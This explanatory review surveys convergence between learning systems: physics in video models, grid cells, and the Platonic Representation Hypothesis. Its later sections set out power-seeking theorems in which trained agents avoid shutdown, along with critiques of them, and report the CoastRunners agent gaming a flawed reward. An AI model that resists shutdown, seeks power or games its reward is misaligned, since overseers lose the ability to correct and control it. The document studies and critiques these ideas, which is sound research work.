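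People filmed and selected those videos, and their choices affected what the network learned. It scored close to chance after training on clips of people doing simple actions such as throwing something, but 128 hours of tutorials were enough for it to score above 70% on every IntPhys principle. However, nobody labelled the videos as possible or impossible, and objects continue to exist regardless of who films them. Researchers have also found intuitions about physical objects in primates, marine mammals, crows and chicks, which makes it more likely that object permanence is convergent.

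Predicting pixels may teach more physics than the VideoMAEv2 result suggests. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) tested six pretrained video models whose training had no term that rewarded correct physics. Given two seconds of history, five reproduced all three levels of physical behaviour in the test. Two models trained from scratch fitted the data more closely but failed on new poses and scenes that the pretrained models could handle. A model that has learned a law can still produce a wrong video if it starts from the wrong positions and speeds or carries them forward incorrectly.

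### Grid cells

Grid cells are neurons that help animals keep track of where they are. As a rat crosses a floor, each grid cell fires at many spots that form a regular hexagonal pattern. Neuroscientists think these cells support path integration, which means working out position from one's own speed and direction. People aren't aware of their grid cells, and the hexagonal pattern doesn't appear in how they navigate, so a network could hardly learn it by imitating human behaviour. If networks that learn to navigate developed the same pattern, that would be strong evidence of convergence.

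In 2018, researchers reported that some units in a recurrent network had developed firing patterns like those of grid cells. According to *Grid cells and their potential application in AI* (2022), the network had learned to predict a simulated agent's movements from data on its location, velocity and head direction. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) reported such patterns in networks that navigate by vision and in networks for non-spatial tasks. Despite the paper's title, the patterns appeared in the navigation networks only "under a proper setting of training parameters".

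In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete showed how much depends on those settings. According to the summary in *Grid cells and their potential application in AI*, they trained hundreds of networks on path integration, and most did not develop grid cells. The networks learned by reproducing the activity of simulated place cells, each of which normally responds to one location. Grid cells appeared only with specific settings and when the place cell's response was a difference of Gaussians, which is a central bump surrounded by a ring of suppression. This shape favours patterns that repeat at one particular spacing, so the researchers had built part of the grid into the training target.

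A researcher who already knows what grid cells look like can keep adjusting a network until they appear, and the result will look like a discovery. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of theories of grid cells, warns that any choice about a network's design or training could have produced the pattern, and that testing them all is often hard. The review still argues that grid cells are well explained as the most efficient code for position that also supports path integration. Cells that each fire at several random places would encode position more efficiently, but they would not support path integration. If so, brains that need such an efficient code may well converge on grid cells, though a network can learn to navigate without them.

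### Separating prediction, law and design

Accurate forecasts and successful probes don't show that a network uses a law. Researchers could test whether it does by changing the network's internal estimate of the force and checking whether the predicted orbit bends by the amount the law implies, much as Li and colleagues changed the encoded board in Othello-GPT.

Researchers can test what the designer contributed by training the same design on data from a simulated world with different laws. For example, they could simulate a universe in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance, and train a network that can use only two positions. If the network's activity matched an inverse-cube force, the designers would have supplied the idea that recent motion is enough, and the network would have learned the exponent from the data. If its activity still matched an inverse-square force, the design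 would have determined the exponent.

Researchers can also keep the training data the same and change how the model is built or trained. Schaeffer and colleagues did this and found that the emergence of grid cells depended heavily on such choices. V-JEPA's results depended on them less. When Garrido and colleagues hid random patches during training instead of large blocks, accuracy on IntPhys fell by only about five points, and a model with 115 million parameters still scored over 85%. Object permanence is therefore less likely than grid cells or Newton's force to be a product of one particular design, although every version of V-JEPA learned it from videos that people had made.

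## Do models trained on different kinds of data end up with the same representations?

V-JEPA learned from video that hidden objects still exist, and a language model can learn the same fact from text, but the two might encode it quite differently. If they encode it the same way, and this is true of most of what they learn, then the source of the data matters less, because any large body of data about the world would lead a capable learner to much the same concepts.

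*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", even when they differ in design, task and type of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, the shadows are photographs and sentences, and different networks work out the same world from them. Researchers usually call the similarity between two networks' representations "alignment". This is unrelated to "alignment" in the sense of an AI system doing what its developers want.

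### Why representations might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes:

- **More tasks.** Fewer representations work well for a thousand tasks than for ten, so networks trained on more tasks have fewer ways to differ.
- **Larger models.** If there is a best representation, a large network is more likely to be able to express it. Small networks have to settle for approximations, which can differ.
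- **A bias to simplicity.** Many representations could fit the same data, but deep networks tend to find simple ones, and the researchers expect this tendency to strengthen with size.

They also worked through an idealised case. Suppose a network learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. Its best strategy is to make the similarity between observations *a* and *b* equal, up to a constant, to

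log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) · P(*b*)) ]

P(*a*, *b*) is the probability that *a* and *b* occur together. If dogs and leads each appear in 10% of scenes, and both appear in 5%, the ratio is 0.05/0.01, so they occur together five times as often as they would by chance. If every event in the world had exactly one picture and one sentence, the pictures would occur together exactly as often as the matching sentences, and a network trained only on pictures would end up with the same similarities as one trained only on sentences.

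Real pictures and sentences don't carry exactly the same information. Huh and colleagues point out that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that it is hard to convey "I believe in the freedom of speech" in a picture. They expect the similarity between two networks' representations to be limited by how much information their data have in common. They also restrict their hypothesis to systems that do many different things, so it doesn't cover AlphaZero.

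The simplicity argument has another weakness when used as evidence about the world. A bias toward simplicity is a property of the learner, so if networks form similar representations because they share this bias, a very different kind of learner might form different ones.

### How researchers measure agreement

Two networks may have different numbers of units, and even in networks of the same size, unit 12 in one has no particular connection to unit 12 in the other. Researchers therefore compare which items each network treats as alike. To compare an image model with a language model, they take photographs with captions, give the photographs to one and the captions to the other, and find each item's *k* nearest neighbours in each model. Mutual nearest-neighbour agreement is the average share of neighbours that the models have in common:

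agreement = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*A*ᵢ ∩ *B*ᵢ| / *k*

Here *n* is the number of items, and *A*ᵢ and *B*ᵢ are the sets of item *i*'s *k* nearest neighbours in the two models. The table shows an invented example with six items and *k* = 2. The wolf and the sledge were both photographed in snow, which affects the image model but not the language model.

| Item | Nearest two, image model | Nearest two, language model | Shared |
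|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 |
| Wolf | dog, sledge | dog, cat | 1 |
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 2 |
| Car | bus, sledge | bus, sledge | 2 |
| Bus | car, sledge | car, sledge | 2 |
| Sledge | wolf, car | car, bus | 1 |

The models share 10 neighbours out of a possible 12, so the agreement is 0.83. Two unrelated models would score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average by chance, because an item can't be its own neighbour. That is 0.4 in this example, but only about 0.01 for the ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items.

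Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses all pairs of items instead of just the nearest neighbours. For each model, researchers make a table of how similar every item is to every other, subtract the averages, and score how closely the two tables match from 0 to 1. The score therefore also depends on whether the models agree about how different unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. Huh and colleagues found only a weak trend with CKA and preferred nearest neighbours, partly because they doubted that comparisons between unrelated things matter.

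Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. They then compared image models with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more similar its representations were to those of the image models. The highest similarity score was 0.16, which is about 16 times the chance level but far below the maximum of 1. They left open whether that should count as strong similarity.

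### From a thousand items to fifteen million

With only 1,024 pictures, two models can agree on a picture's nearest neighbour because there are few similar pictures to choose from. If the collection contains just two cars, both models will probably pick the second car as the nearest neighbour of the first. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested whether the agreement would hold in a larger collection. They kept the same 1,024 pictures as starting points but looked for their neighbours among up to a million items from Wikipedia, and then among 15 million from the wider web.

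For the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama, agreement fell from 0.135 to 0.008 on the ten nearest neighbours and from 0.058 to 0.001 on the single nearest neighbour. In a large collection, the two models might make different but reasonable matches. For example, the image model might match a car with another photographed from the same angle, while the language model matches it with one of the same make.

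Finding the same ten items among millions is a much harder test, so some fall in scores is expected. But pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. Some of these pairs were closely related, such as two sizes of OpenLlama, but DINOv2 and the image half of CLIP, which were trained in different ways, also matched well. Poor captions don't explain the fall, because it also occurred when the researchers replaced the Wikipedia captions with AI-written descriptions of about 500 words.

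When Koepke and colleagues defined an item's neighbourhood as the nearest 1% of the collection, agreement hardly changed as the collection grew. In a collection of 15 million items, that neighbourhood contains 150,000. An image model and a language model can both place an item among the 150,000 nearest to a picture and still rank different items as the few most like that picture.

They also tested whether newer language models continue the trend that Huh and colleagues reported. Across 55 language models, agreement with DINOv2 levelled off as scores rose on tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement less accurately than guessing their average would have. The trend partly continued on tests closer to plain text prediction.

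The levelling-off may depend on the captions. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models with a newer image model, DINOv3. With long, careful captions written by people, the language models' scores on a general-knowledge test correlated at 0.66 with their agreement with DINOv3. The correlation was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions and a statistically insignificant 0.26 with another set of short captions. Length was not the main reason for the difference, because the correlation was still 0.59 after the researchers cut the careful captions to a tenth of their length. The models' mathematical ability was not significantly related to their agreement with DINOv3.

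The trend still exists for newer models when the captions describe the pictures well. But Herbst and colleagues looked for ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so they measured agreement about the nearest 1%. Their results don't show that stronger language models agree with image models about finer distinctions. Koepke and colleagues found that the trend disappeared when they looked for ten neighbours among a million items.

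### Broad categories and fine distinctions

To find out what the models agree about, Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, with AI-written captions. They ranked all pairs of photographs from most to least alike in each model, then calculated how strongly different models' rankings correlated. The correlation between image and language models was only 51 to 58% of the correlation between image models. With CKA, another measure of how similar models' representations are, it was 83 to 92%.

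The difference arises because CKA gives most weight to the few directions in which a model's activity varies most. When the researchers kept only the three strongest directions in DINOv2 and OpenLlama, the correlation between their rankings was 0.75, and when they restored the rest, it fell to 0.55. Restoring the weaker directions barely reduced the agreement between two image models or two language models, so those directions were not just noise. Models of the same type seem to organise the details in a similar way, which differs between image and language models.

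Koepke and colleagues conclude that images and text lead to the same broad categories but a different arrangement within them, though one of their results fits this less well. Within single categories, the correlation between image and language models was 77 to 85% of that between image models. For the averages of whole categories, it was 0.79, or about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of image models. By this measure, image and language models differ about as much between categories as within them. The evidence for a large gap in the complete ranking is therefore stronger than the evidence that the models share categories and differ only in the details.

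### What null calibration removes

A similarity score can also be high for reasons unrelated to what the models have learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić) found that a network's width can inflate some scores. The paper also found that depth can inflate the reported score, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so their highest score will tend to be larger by chance.

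Null calibration corrects for both problems:

1. Calculate the score for the real pairs of pictures and captions, including the search for the best layers.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, and repeat the whole calculation.
3. Do this many times, for example 200, and find a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. Convert the real score *s* to (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if *s* is below τ.

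For example, if the real score is 0.30 and the threshold is 0.20, the calibrated score is 0.10/0.80, or 0.125. A perfect score stays at 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models, using the same 1,024 Wikipedia items as Huh and colleagues. Before calibration, CKA rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. Calibration reduced this to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that measures distances between close items showed no agreement after calibration, which suggests that the models' representations matched in which items were neighbours but not in how close those neighbours were.

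The researchers therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that networks converge on which inputs they represent close together but not on the overall arrangement of their representations.

### The dispute over local agreement

Koepke and colleagues accept that the agreement about neighbours is real but dispute that it is local. Ten neighbours among 1,024 items are the nearest 1%, and in such a small and varied collection, an item may share only a broad category with them. When they looked at much smaller neighbourhoods in larger collections, the agreement fell sharply. They argue that the "local" agreement that survives calibration and the "global" agreement that disappears both reflect the same coarse overlap.

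They also think that the short Wikipedia captions limited what Gröger and colleagues could find. With longer captions for the same pictures, calibrated CKA reached 0.82, so image and language models can share a good deal of overall structure. This doesn't refute the claim that CKA fails to rise with model size, because a score can be high without rising as models grow.

The measurements in the two papers are therefore compatible, and the dispute is mostly about what to call them. Koepke and colleagues have better evidence about fine distinctions because they varied the neighbourhood size and tested larger collections than Gröger and colleagues did. Any claim that larger models agree more still needs the calibration.

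The contrast between local and global agreement may be misleading. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You et al., 2026) points out that the local measures in earlier comparisons used only which items are neighbours, while the global measures also used distances, so the two differed in more than scale. According to the summary in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), You et al. found agreement at both scales when they ignored distances. Their global test used minimum spanning trees, which connect all the items using links with the shortest possible total length.

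The agreement score for two models also depends partly on the pictures used to test them. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) sorted the Wikipedia pictures by how much four image models agreed about each one. Image and language models agreed with each other up to twice as much on the pictures where the image models agreed most as on the others.

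### The case for convergence

The agreement between image and language models is not trivial, even though scores for fine detail are low. Herbst and colleagues found that DINOv2 and DINOv3 scored above 0.3 for agreement with some language models on well-captioned pictures. The image and text halves of CLIP scored lower, even though CLIP is explicitly trained to match pictures with captions. Two image models, or two language models, scored about 0.5, so these image and language models, which had never been trained together, agreed more than half as much as models trained on the same kind of data.

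Huh and colleagues also derived arrangements of colours from models trained on text and from counts of which colours occur near each other in photographs. Both arrangements roughly matched human perception, with similar colours close together. The photographs had no captions, but they still carried some human influence, because cameras record colour in three channels that suit human eyes.

The most striking result comes from text models alone. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, worked with models that give a whole passage of text a single embedding. They trained a translator between two such models without ever giving it embeddings of the same passage from both. It received a million embeddings from each model, all of different passages, and had to meet three main requirements:

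- The embeddings from both models should look statistically alike once converted into a common form.
- Translating an embedding into the other model's format and back should return the original.
- Passages that were similar before translation should be similar afterwards.

The translator could succeed only if the two sets of embeddings had much the same shape. It then translated embeddings of new passages from the GTR model into the format of another model, Granite, which has a different underlying network. In batches of 8,192 passages, the real Granite embedding closest to the translation was the correct one 99% of the time. Without translation, this was true about 0% of the time. When the researchers dropped any one of the three requirements in a test on another pair of models, the method failed.

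The method did not always work. On medical records, which differ greatly from the Wikipedia-based training text, the share of correct matches ranged from 1% to 100% depending on the models. For translations to and from CLIP, which learned partly from images, it ranged from zero to 72%. All the models had also learned from human text, so Jha and colleagues' results are strong evidence that different networks find the same structure in human writing, but not that a model trained without human writing would find it too.

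Models of matter are a better test of that. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compared models that process molecules, materials and proteins. Their representations were significantly similar despite differences in design, training task and input format, and better-performing models had more similar representations. People chose which substances to include and how to describe them, and different models may have learned from some of the same examples. But protein structures don't express human opinions, so it is hard to explain the similarity as something the models copied from those opinions.

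The similarity alone does not establish the study's conclusion that the models are learning a common representation of physical reality. In the orbit experiments, networks given a long history represented Kepler's ellipses better than Newton's force. Several such networks could have very similar representations without any of them having learned the force.

### Comparisons with brains

If capable learners converge, artificial networks should also come to resemble brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that compared language models with brain scans. In most of them, researchers gave people and a model the same text, speech or pictures, then fitted a linear formula to predict the brain activity from the model's activity. They took a more accurate prediction for a brain region to mean that the model was more similar to that region.

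Larger models usually predicted brain activity better, which López-Cardona and colleagues count in favour of the hypothesis. But a larger model also gives the formula more numbers to use, which can improve the prediction whatever the model has learned. When experimenters in one of the studies compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. In another study, models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. This suggests that a model's resemblance to the brain stops growing long before its ability does.

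Language models learn from sentences that human brains produced, so even a perfect match between a model's representations and a brain's would not show that the two converged independently. The model could have inherited the representations from human text. Brain comparisons would be more informative for a network trained on data that people had little part in producing.

### Human influence on the pictures and captions

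Comparisons between image and language models have the same problem, because people produced both the pictures and the text. This is true even when the image model learns without captions, as DINOv2 does, and the language model learns without pictures. If both models separate weddings from funerals, this may be because the distinction matters to people, who photograph and write about the two occasions differently.

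The test items have the same bias, because captions describe what their writers found worth mentioning. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that reason and perform like people, so the models they keep may be more alike than the full range of possible intelligent systems.

Experimenters could reduce this influence by using cameras that take pictures at random times and places, and replacing the captions with readings from another instrument, such as radar. If a model trained only on the pictures and a model trained only on the radar readings represented the same scenes as similar, human choices would be a much less likely explanation. Both models would still be trained on data from the same world, and probably have the same network design, so it would also help to vary the design.

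Similar behaviour is even weaker evidence that two models share the same representations. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) proposes that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured" and "entangled" representations. A network with a fractured representation stores what should be one piece of knowledge as several disconnected pieces. In an entangled representation, things that should be independent affect each other. Suppose two networks draw the same symmetrical face, but one uses a single rule for both eyes and the other uses a separate rule for each. A change that enlarges both eyes in the first network might enlarge only one in the second. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two networks can be equivalent on ordinary data and still respond differently to interventions.

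The hypothesis is that networks tend to be fractured, not that all of them are. Even so, it means that equally good answers don't show that two models have the same concepts. Neighbour agreement is better evidence because it depends on internal activity, but it doesn't show how either network uses that activity.

### Shared concepts and different goals

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that similarity scores aren't enough to determine what a pattern of activity represents. Suppose a pattern occurs when a network receives a picture of a dog, and sometimes when it receives a picture of a horse in bad light. The pattern might represent dogs and occasionally occur in error, or it might represent anything that looks roughly like a dog. Its correlation with the pictures is consistent with both interpretations. Landau and Keren say that to choose between them,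 researchers need to know what the rest of the system does with the pattern.

Similar representations are even weaker evidence of similar goals. AlphaZero uses one network to play both White and Black, so both sides have the same representations of king safety and material, but each tries to prevent what the other is trying to achieve. Similarly, a doctor and a poisoner may agree about which doses are dangerous but use that knowledge for opposite purposes.

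The similarity measures don't capture a model's goals. Suppose someone copied a network that chooses actions and reversed only its last step, so that the copy took the action the original ranked lowest. The earlier layers of the two networks would score a perfect 1 on both mutual nearest-neighbour agreement and CKA, although the networks would behave in opposite ways. Most comparisons also involve models that process pictures or text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the hypothesis as largely unexplored for models that predict the results of actions, and even those models need not rank some results above others.

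Shared concepts could still be useful for AI safety. If a model has a concept of harm close to the human one, people can more easily find it with a probe, check whether it affects the model's decisions, and refer to it in instructions. How useful this is may depend on whether the model also shares fine human distinctions, such as between persuasion and manipulation. Agreement between image and language models doesn't show whether it does, because pictures contain little information about such distinctions.

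An AI system that understands "being switched off" just as people do could therefore be indifferent to it, welcome it or try to prevent it. To find out which, researchers have to study what the system chooses and what its training rewarded.

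## Is there a reason to expect any capable agent to seek survival and power?

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that even a system that is indifferent to shutdown in itself has a reason to avoid it if it cares about almost anything else. As *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarises the argument, nearly any system that pursues a goal rationally will also try to become more efficient, keep its goal unchanged, gain resources and stay switched on, even if nobody programmed it to. A machine that makes paperclips and a machine that protects whales would both achieve less if someone turned them off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later restated this as the instrumental convergence thesis. He combined it with the claim that intelligence and final goals are largely independent, so a very capable system might not have goals that people would like.

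This argument doesn't depend on AI systems resembling people. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) stresses that the reason to expect power-seeking is that power is useful for pursuing objectives, not that humans seek it. If the argument is right, seeking survival and power is a convergent trait, and removing human text from the training data would not reliably prevent it. But the informal version doesn't make clear what "power" means or how many goals count as "nearly any".

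### A definition of power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made both ideas precise. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent making a series of choices. Such a process has these parts:

- a set of states that the world can be in, and a set of actions;
- a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state, based only on the current state and the agent's action;
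- a reward function *R*, which gives each state a number;
- a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward *t* steps away count γᵗ times as much as the same reward now.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much discounted reward as possible. Turner and colleagues fixed the states, actions and probabilities but varied the reward function to work out what is optimal for most goals.

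They defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. If *V*\*(*s*, γ) is the total reward that an optimal policy collects from state *s* onwards, then

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because an agent already in *s* can't control that reward. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step, so the result doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

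### A room with three exits

Suppose an agent stands in a hallway. It can enter a permanent shutdown state, or it can enter a room that leads to three other permanent states, A, B and C. Each state's reward is an independent random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

In the shutdown state, the agent receives the same reward at every step. That reward averages 1/2, so the state's POWER is 1/2. From the room, the agent can choose the best of three end states. The highest of *n* such random rewards averages *n*/(*n* + 1), so the room's POWER is 3/4.

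An agent that cares enough about the distant future will choose between shutdown and the room almost entirely by the rewards of the end states they lead to. Each of the four end states, including shutdown, is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best one lies beyond the room three times in four. If the room led to nine end states, the best one would lie beyond it nine times in ten. An agent that cares only about the next step would compare the reward for shutdown with the reward for standing in the room, and would choose each half the time.

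The three-in-four result holds even if the rewards are not spread evenly. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways. The highest reward goes to shutdown in six of these and to A, B or C in the other 18. Whenever shutdown has the highest reward, swapping its reward with that of A, B or C produces a goal that favours the room.

Turner and colleagues generalised this symmetry argument. Roughly, if the possible futures after action A include a relabelled copy of those after action B, then A is optimal for at least as many of the rearranged reward functions as B. In Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by a ghost can reach only a single "game over" state, while a surviving player can reach thousands of others. Avoiding the ghosts is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's score.

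However, the action that leads to more power is not always optimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the second action is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions. Reaching the state with more power requires a detour that isn't worthwhile for most goals.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

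The theorem describes optimal policies in a finite environment that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal and that agents usually can't observe everything in real tasks. They also count every rearrangement of the rewards equally, although designers try to choose good reward functions and so are more likely to choose some than others.

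*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, drops the requirement that agents be optimal. Its argument depends instead on whether changing a decision-maker's goal, or some other setting, can redirect its choices. An agent that often makes mistakes can still meet this condition.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) applies this result to agents whose goals come from training. One of its examples is CoinRun, a game that rewards an agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's experience. If someone moves the coin, an agent that learned "reach the end" runs past it. Krakovna and Kramar use the term "training-compatible goal set" for all the reward functions that fit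 the agent's behaviour in training.

They then consider an agent in a new situation where it can choose to shut down and cannot return to any state it visited in training. Training didn't determine the rewards of the new states, so swapping those rewards leaves the goal compatible with training. If the agent can reach *n* states that it could keep revisiting, and it cares enough about the future, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. With three such states, that is again three in four.

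The proof also assumes that the agent learns a goal at all, that training picks this goal at random from the compatible set, and that no reward is negative. The last assumption makes staying on more attractive, because the agent receives the shutdown reward only once but can collect the others repeatedly. If staying on mostly brought penalties, shutting down could be the better choice.

The assumption about random goals is the hardest to defend. Thorstad objects that experience affects how an agent behaves in unfamiliar situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. Learners have inductive biases, so they don't treat every goal that fits their training as equally likely. But these biases don't necessarily favour accepting shutdown, and the CoinRun agent generalised to the wrong goal. To predict what an agent will do,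 researchers need to know which generalisations it favours, and the theorem doesn't show this.

Turner has also become more sceptical. In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an informal explanation of the original theorem, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner's main objection is that the explanation gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. Reward changes a network's weights during training, but the trained network does not necessarily try to maximise reward. A theorem about what is optimal for a reward function may therefore reveal little about the network's goals, if it has any. Turner considers the 2022 paper more realistic in this respect.

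### The gap between avoiding shutdown and disempowering people

An agent that avoids shutdown might still have no interest in ruling anyone. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this gap is the main weakness in using the theorems as evidence of catastrophic risk. Showing that power helps with many goals does not show that many agents will pursue it, or that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank to get it, even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law.

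Turner and colleagues proved results about keeping options open, including by avoiding shutdown, but they only conjectured that optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad points out that an agent could resist shutdown, or want to be better able to achieve its goals, because it wants to help people. Thorstad also cites the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's point that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

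Thorstad's "Dreamland" example challenges the theorem's way of counting. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. In the hallway example, if nine Dreamland states replaced shutdown and all rewards were still independent, the best of the 12 end states would be in Dreamland three times in four. The agent would then give up its influence on the outside world as often as it previously avoided shutdown.

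A sensible agent might regard all nine states as much the same. But then their rewards would not be independent, and counting them as nine separate chances of finding the best outcome would be wrong. The same is true of the states beyond the room, since an agent that cares only about whales may be indifferent between thousands of states in which the whales do equally well. The three-in-four figure therefore depends on an assumption about agents' goals, namely which differences between states matter to them.

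Thorstad also argues that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. It isn't just luck that someone who would help an old woman across the street has no preference for robbing her. The number of possible bad goals is a poor guide to how likely training is to produce one.

### Tarsney's partial defence

The best available reply is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which responds to Gallow and to an earlier version of the critique, Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney compares the sets of lotteries that an agent can choose from, rather than counting states. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. If one choice offers every lottery that another does, plus more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to take it. If the choice extends the available lotteries in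 every direction, the agent is almost certain to take it.

Tarsney applies this to survival. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so it has only one lottery left. An agent that survives can usually get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has other choices too. Dreamland does not undermine this argument, because splitting a state into nine does not affect whether one set of lotteries contains another. Tarsney concedes that the argument is an idealisation, because doing nothing while switched on may not have quite the same results as being switched off, especially if people respond by trying harder to shut the agent down. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Gallow, by contrast, found biases towards preserving one's desires and keeping choices open, but no reason to think an agent is more likely than not to promote its own survival.

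In most real choices, an agent also gains some options and loses others, and Tarsney proves that no general measure of power can settle all such choices. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One choice lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving a one-third chance of each of the others. Another lets it raise any one outcome's probability to a half, leaving a one-sixth chance of each of the rest. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the others equally does better with the first choice, because the second leaves a one-sixth chance of the outcome it hates. An agent that wants only one outcome does better with the second, which gives it a one-half chance of that outcome instead of one-third. Predicting which choice most agents would make therefore requires knowing more about their goals.

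Tarsney thinks the argument is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome. That power would help with nearly any goal, so many agents would sacrifice a lot or take large risks to get it. The argument is much less predictive when many agents limit one another's power, as people do now.

This only partly closes the gap that Thorstad identifies. An agent could gain near-absolute power without taking any from others if everyone else were happy to defer to it. When agents want different things and won't defer, one agent's gain is likely to be at least partly another's loss, but Tarsney leaves the exact conditions for future work. Tarsney also doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals. Agents that care about people may have little interest in taking power from them, if designers can reliably produce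 such agents. Tarsney's case is therefore stronger as a reason not to assume that an unknown agent is harmless than as a forecast of what AI systems will do.

### What the theorems predict without human text

None of the theorems depends on whether an agent learned from human text. They apply to a game-playing agent as much as to a language model, provided the agent pursues a goal and shutdown would limit what it can achieve. If such an agent's goal were chosen at random, it should be more likely to favour avoiding shutdown when shutdown rules out more outcomes and when the agent gives more weight to the distant future.

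Great ability isn't enough to create this incentive. AlphaZero's chess positions contain no off-switch, so whether to protect one never arises.

Thorstad argues that advanced systems would probably not misunderstand their goals disastrously, partly because language models show moral understanding. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This argument is weaker for a system that has learned only from games or physical data, because any concern for people would have to come from its rewards or some other part of its training. Its goals still wouldn't be random, because people would choose the rewards.

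The theorems don't establish whether trained agents learn stable goals or how they behave when they first encounter an off-switch. The next section covers experiments on these questions. Experimenters could also test the dispute about counting directly by training agents without any shutdown option, then offering some agents a single shutdown state and others nine that differ only in the colour of a light. If both groups avoided shutdown equally often, the number of states would not be driving their choice.

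## Which dispositions appear in agents that have never seen human text?

Since at least 2016, researchers have trained agents from random starting weights, without any text, and recorded how they behave. Most of this work used small games and predates 2025. If such an agent cheats, bluffs or protects itself, it can't have learned this behavior from human writing, so it must come from the game, the reward or the learning method.

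### Exploiting a flawed reward

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course, not by making progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play for points. It found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but the agent's average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

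The points for targets worked as a shaping reward, a bonus for steps on the way to the real objective. As DeepMind (2020) explains, such bonuses can change which behaviour is best. A designer can prevent this by giving each situation *s* a potential Φ(*s*), such as the distance covered along the track, and paying a bonus of

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

for moving from *s* to *s*′. If the discount rate γ is 1, a boat that moves three squares forward and three back gains 3 and loses 3, so going in circles earns nothing. In CoastRunners, every circle paid again.

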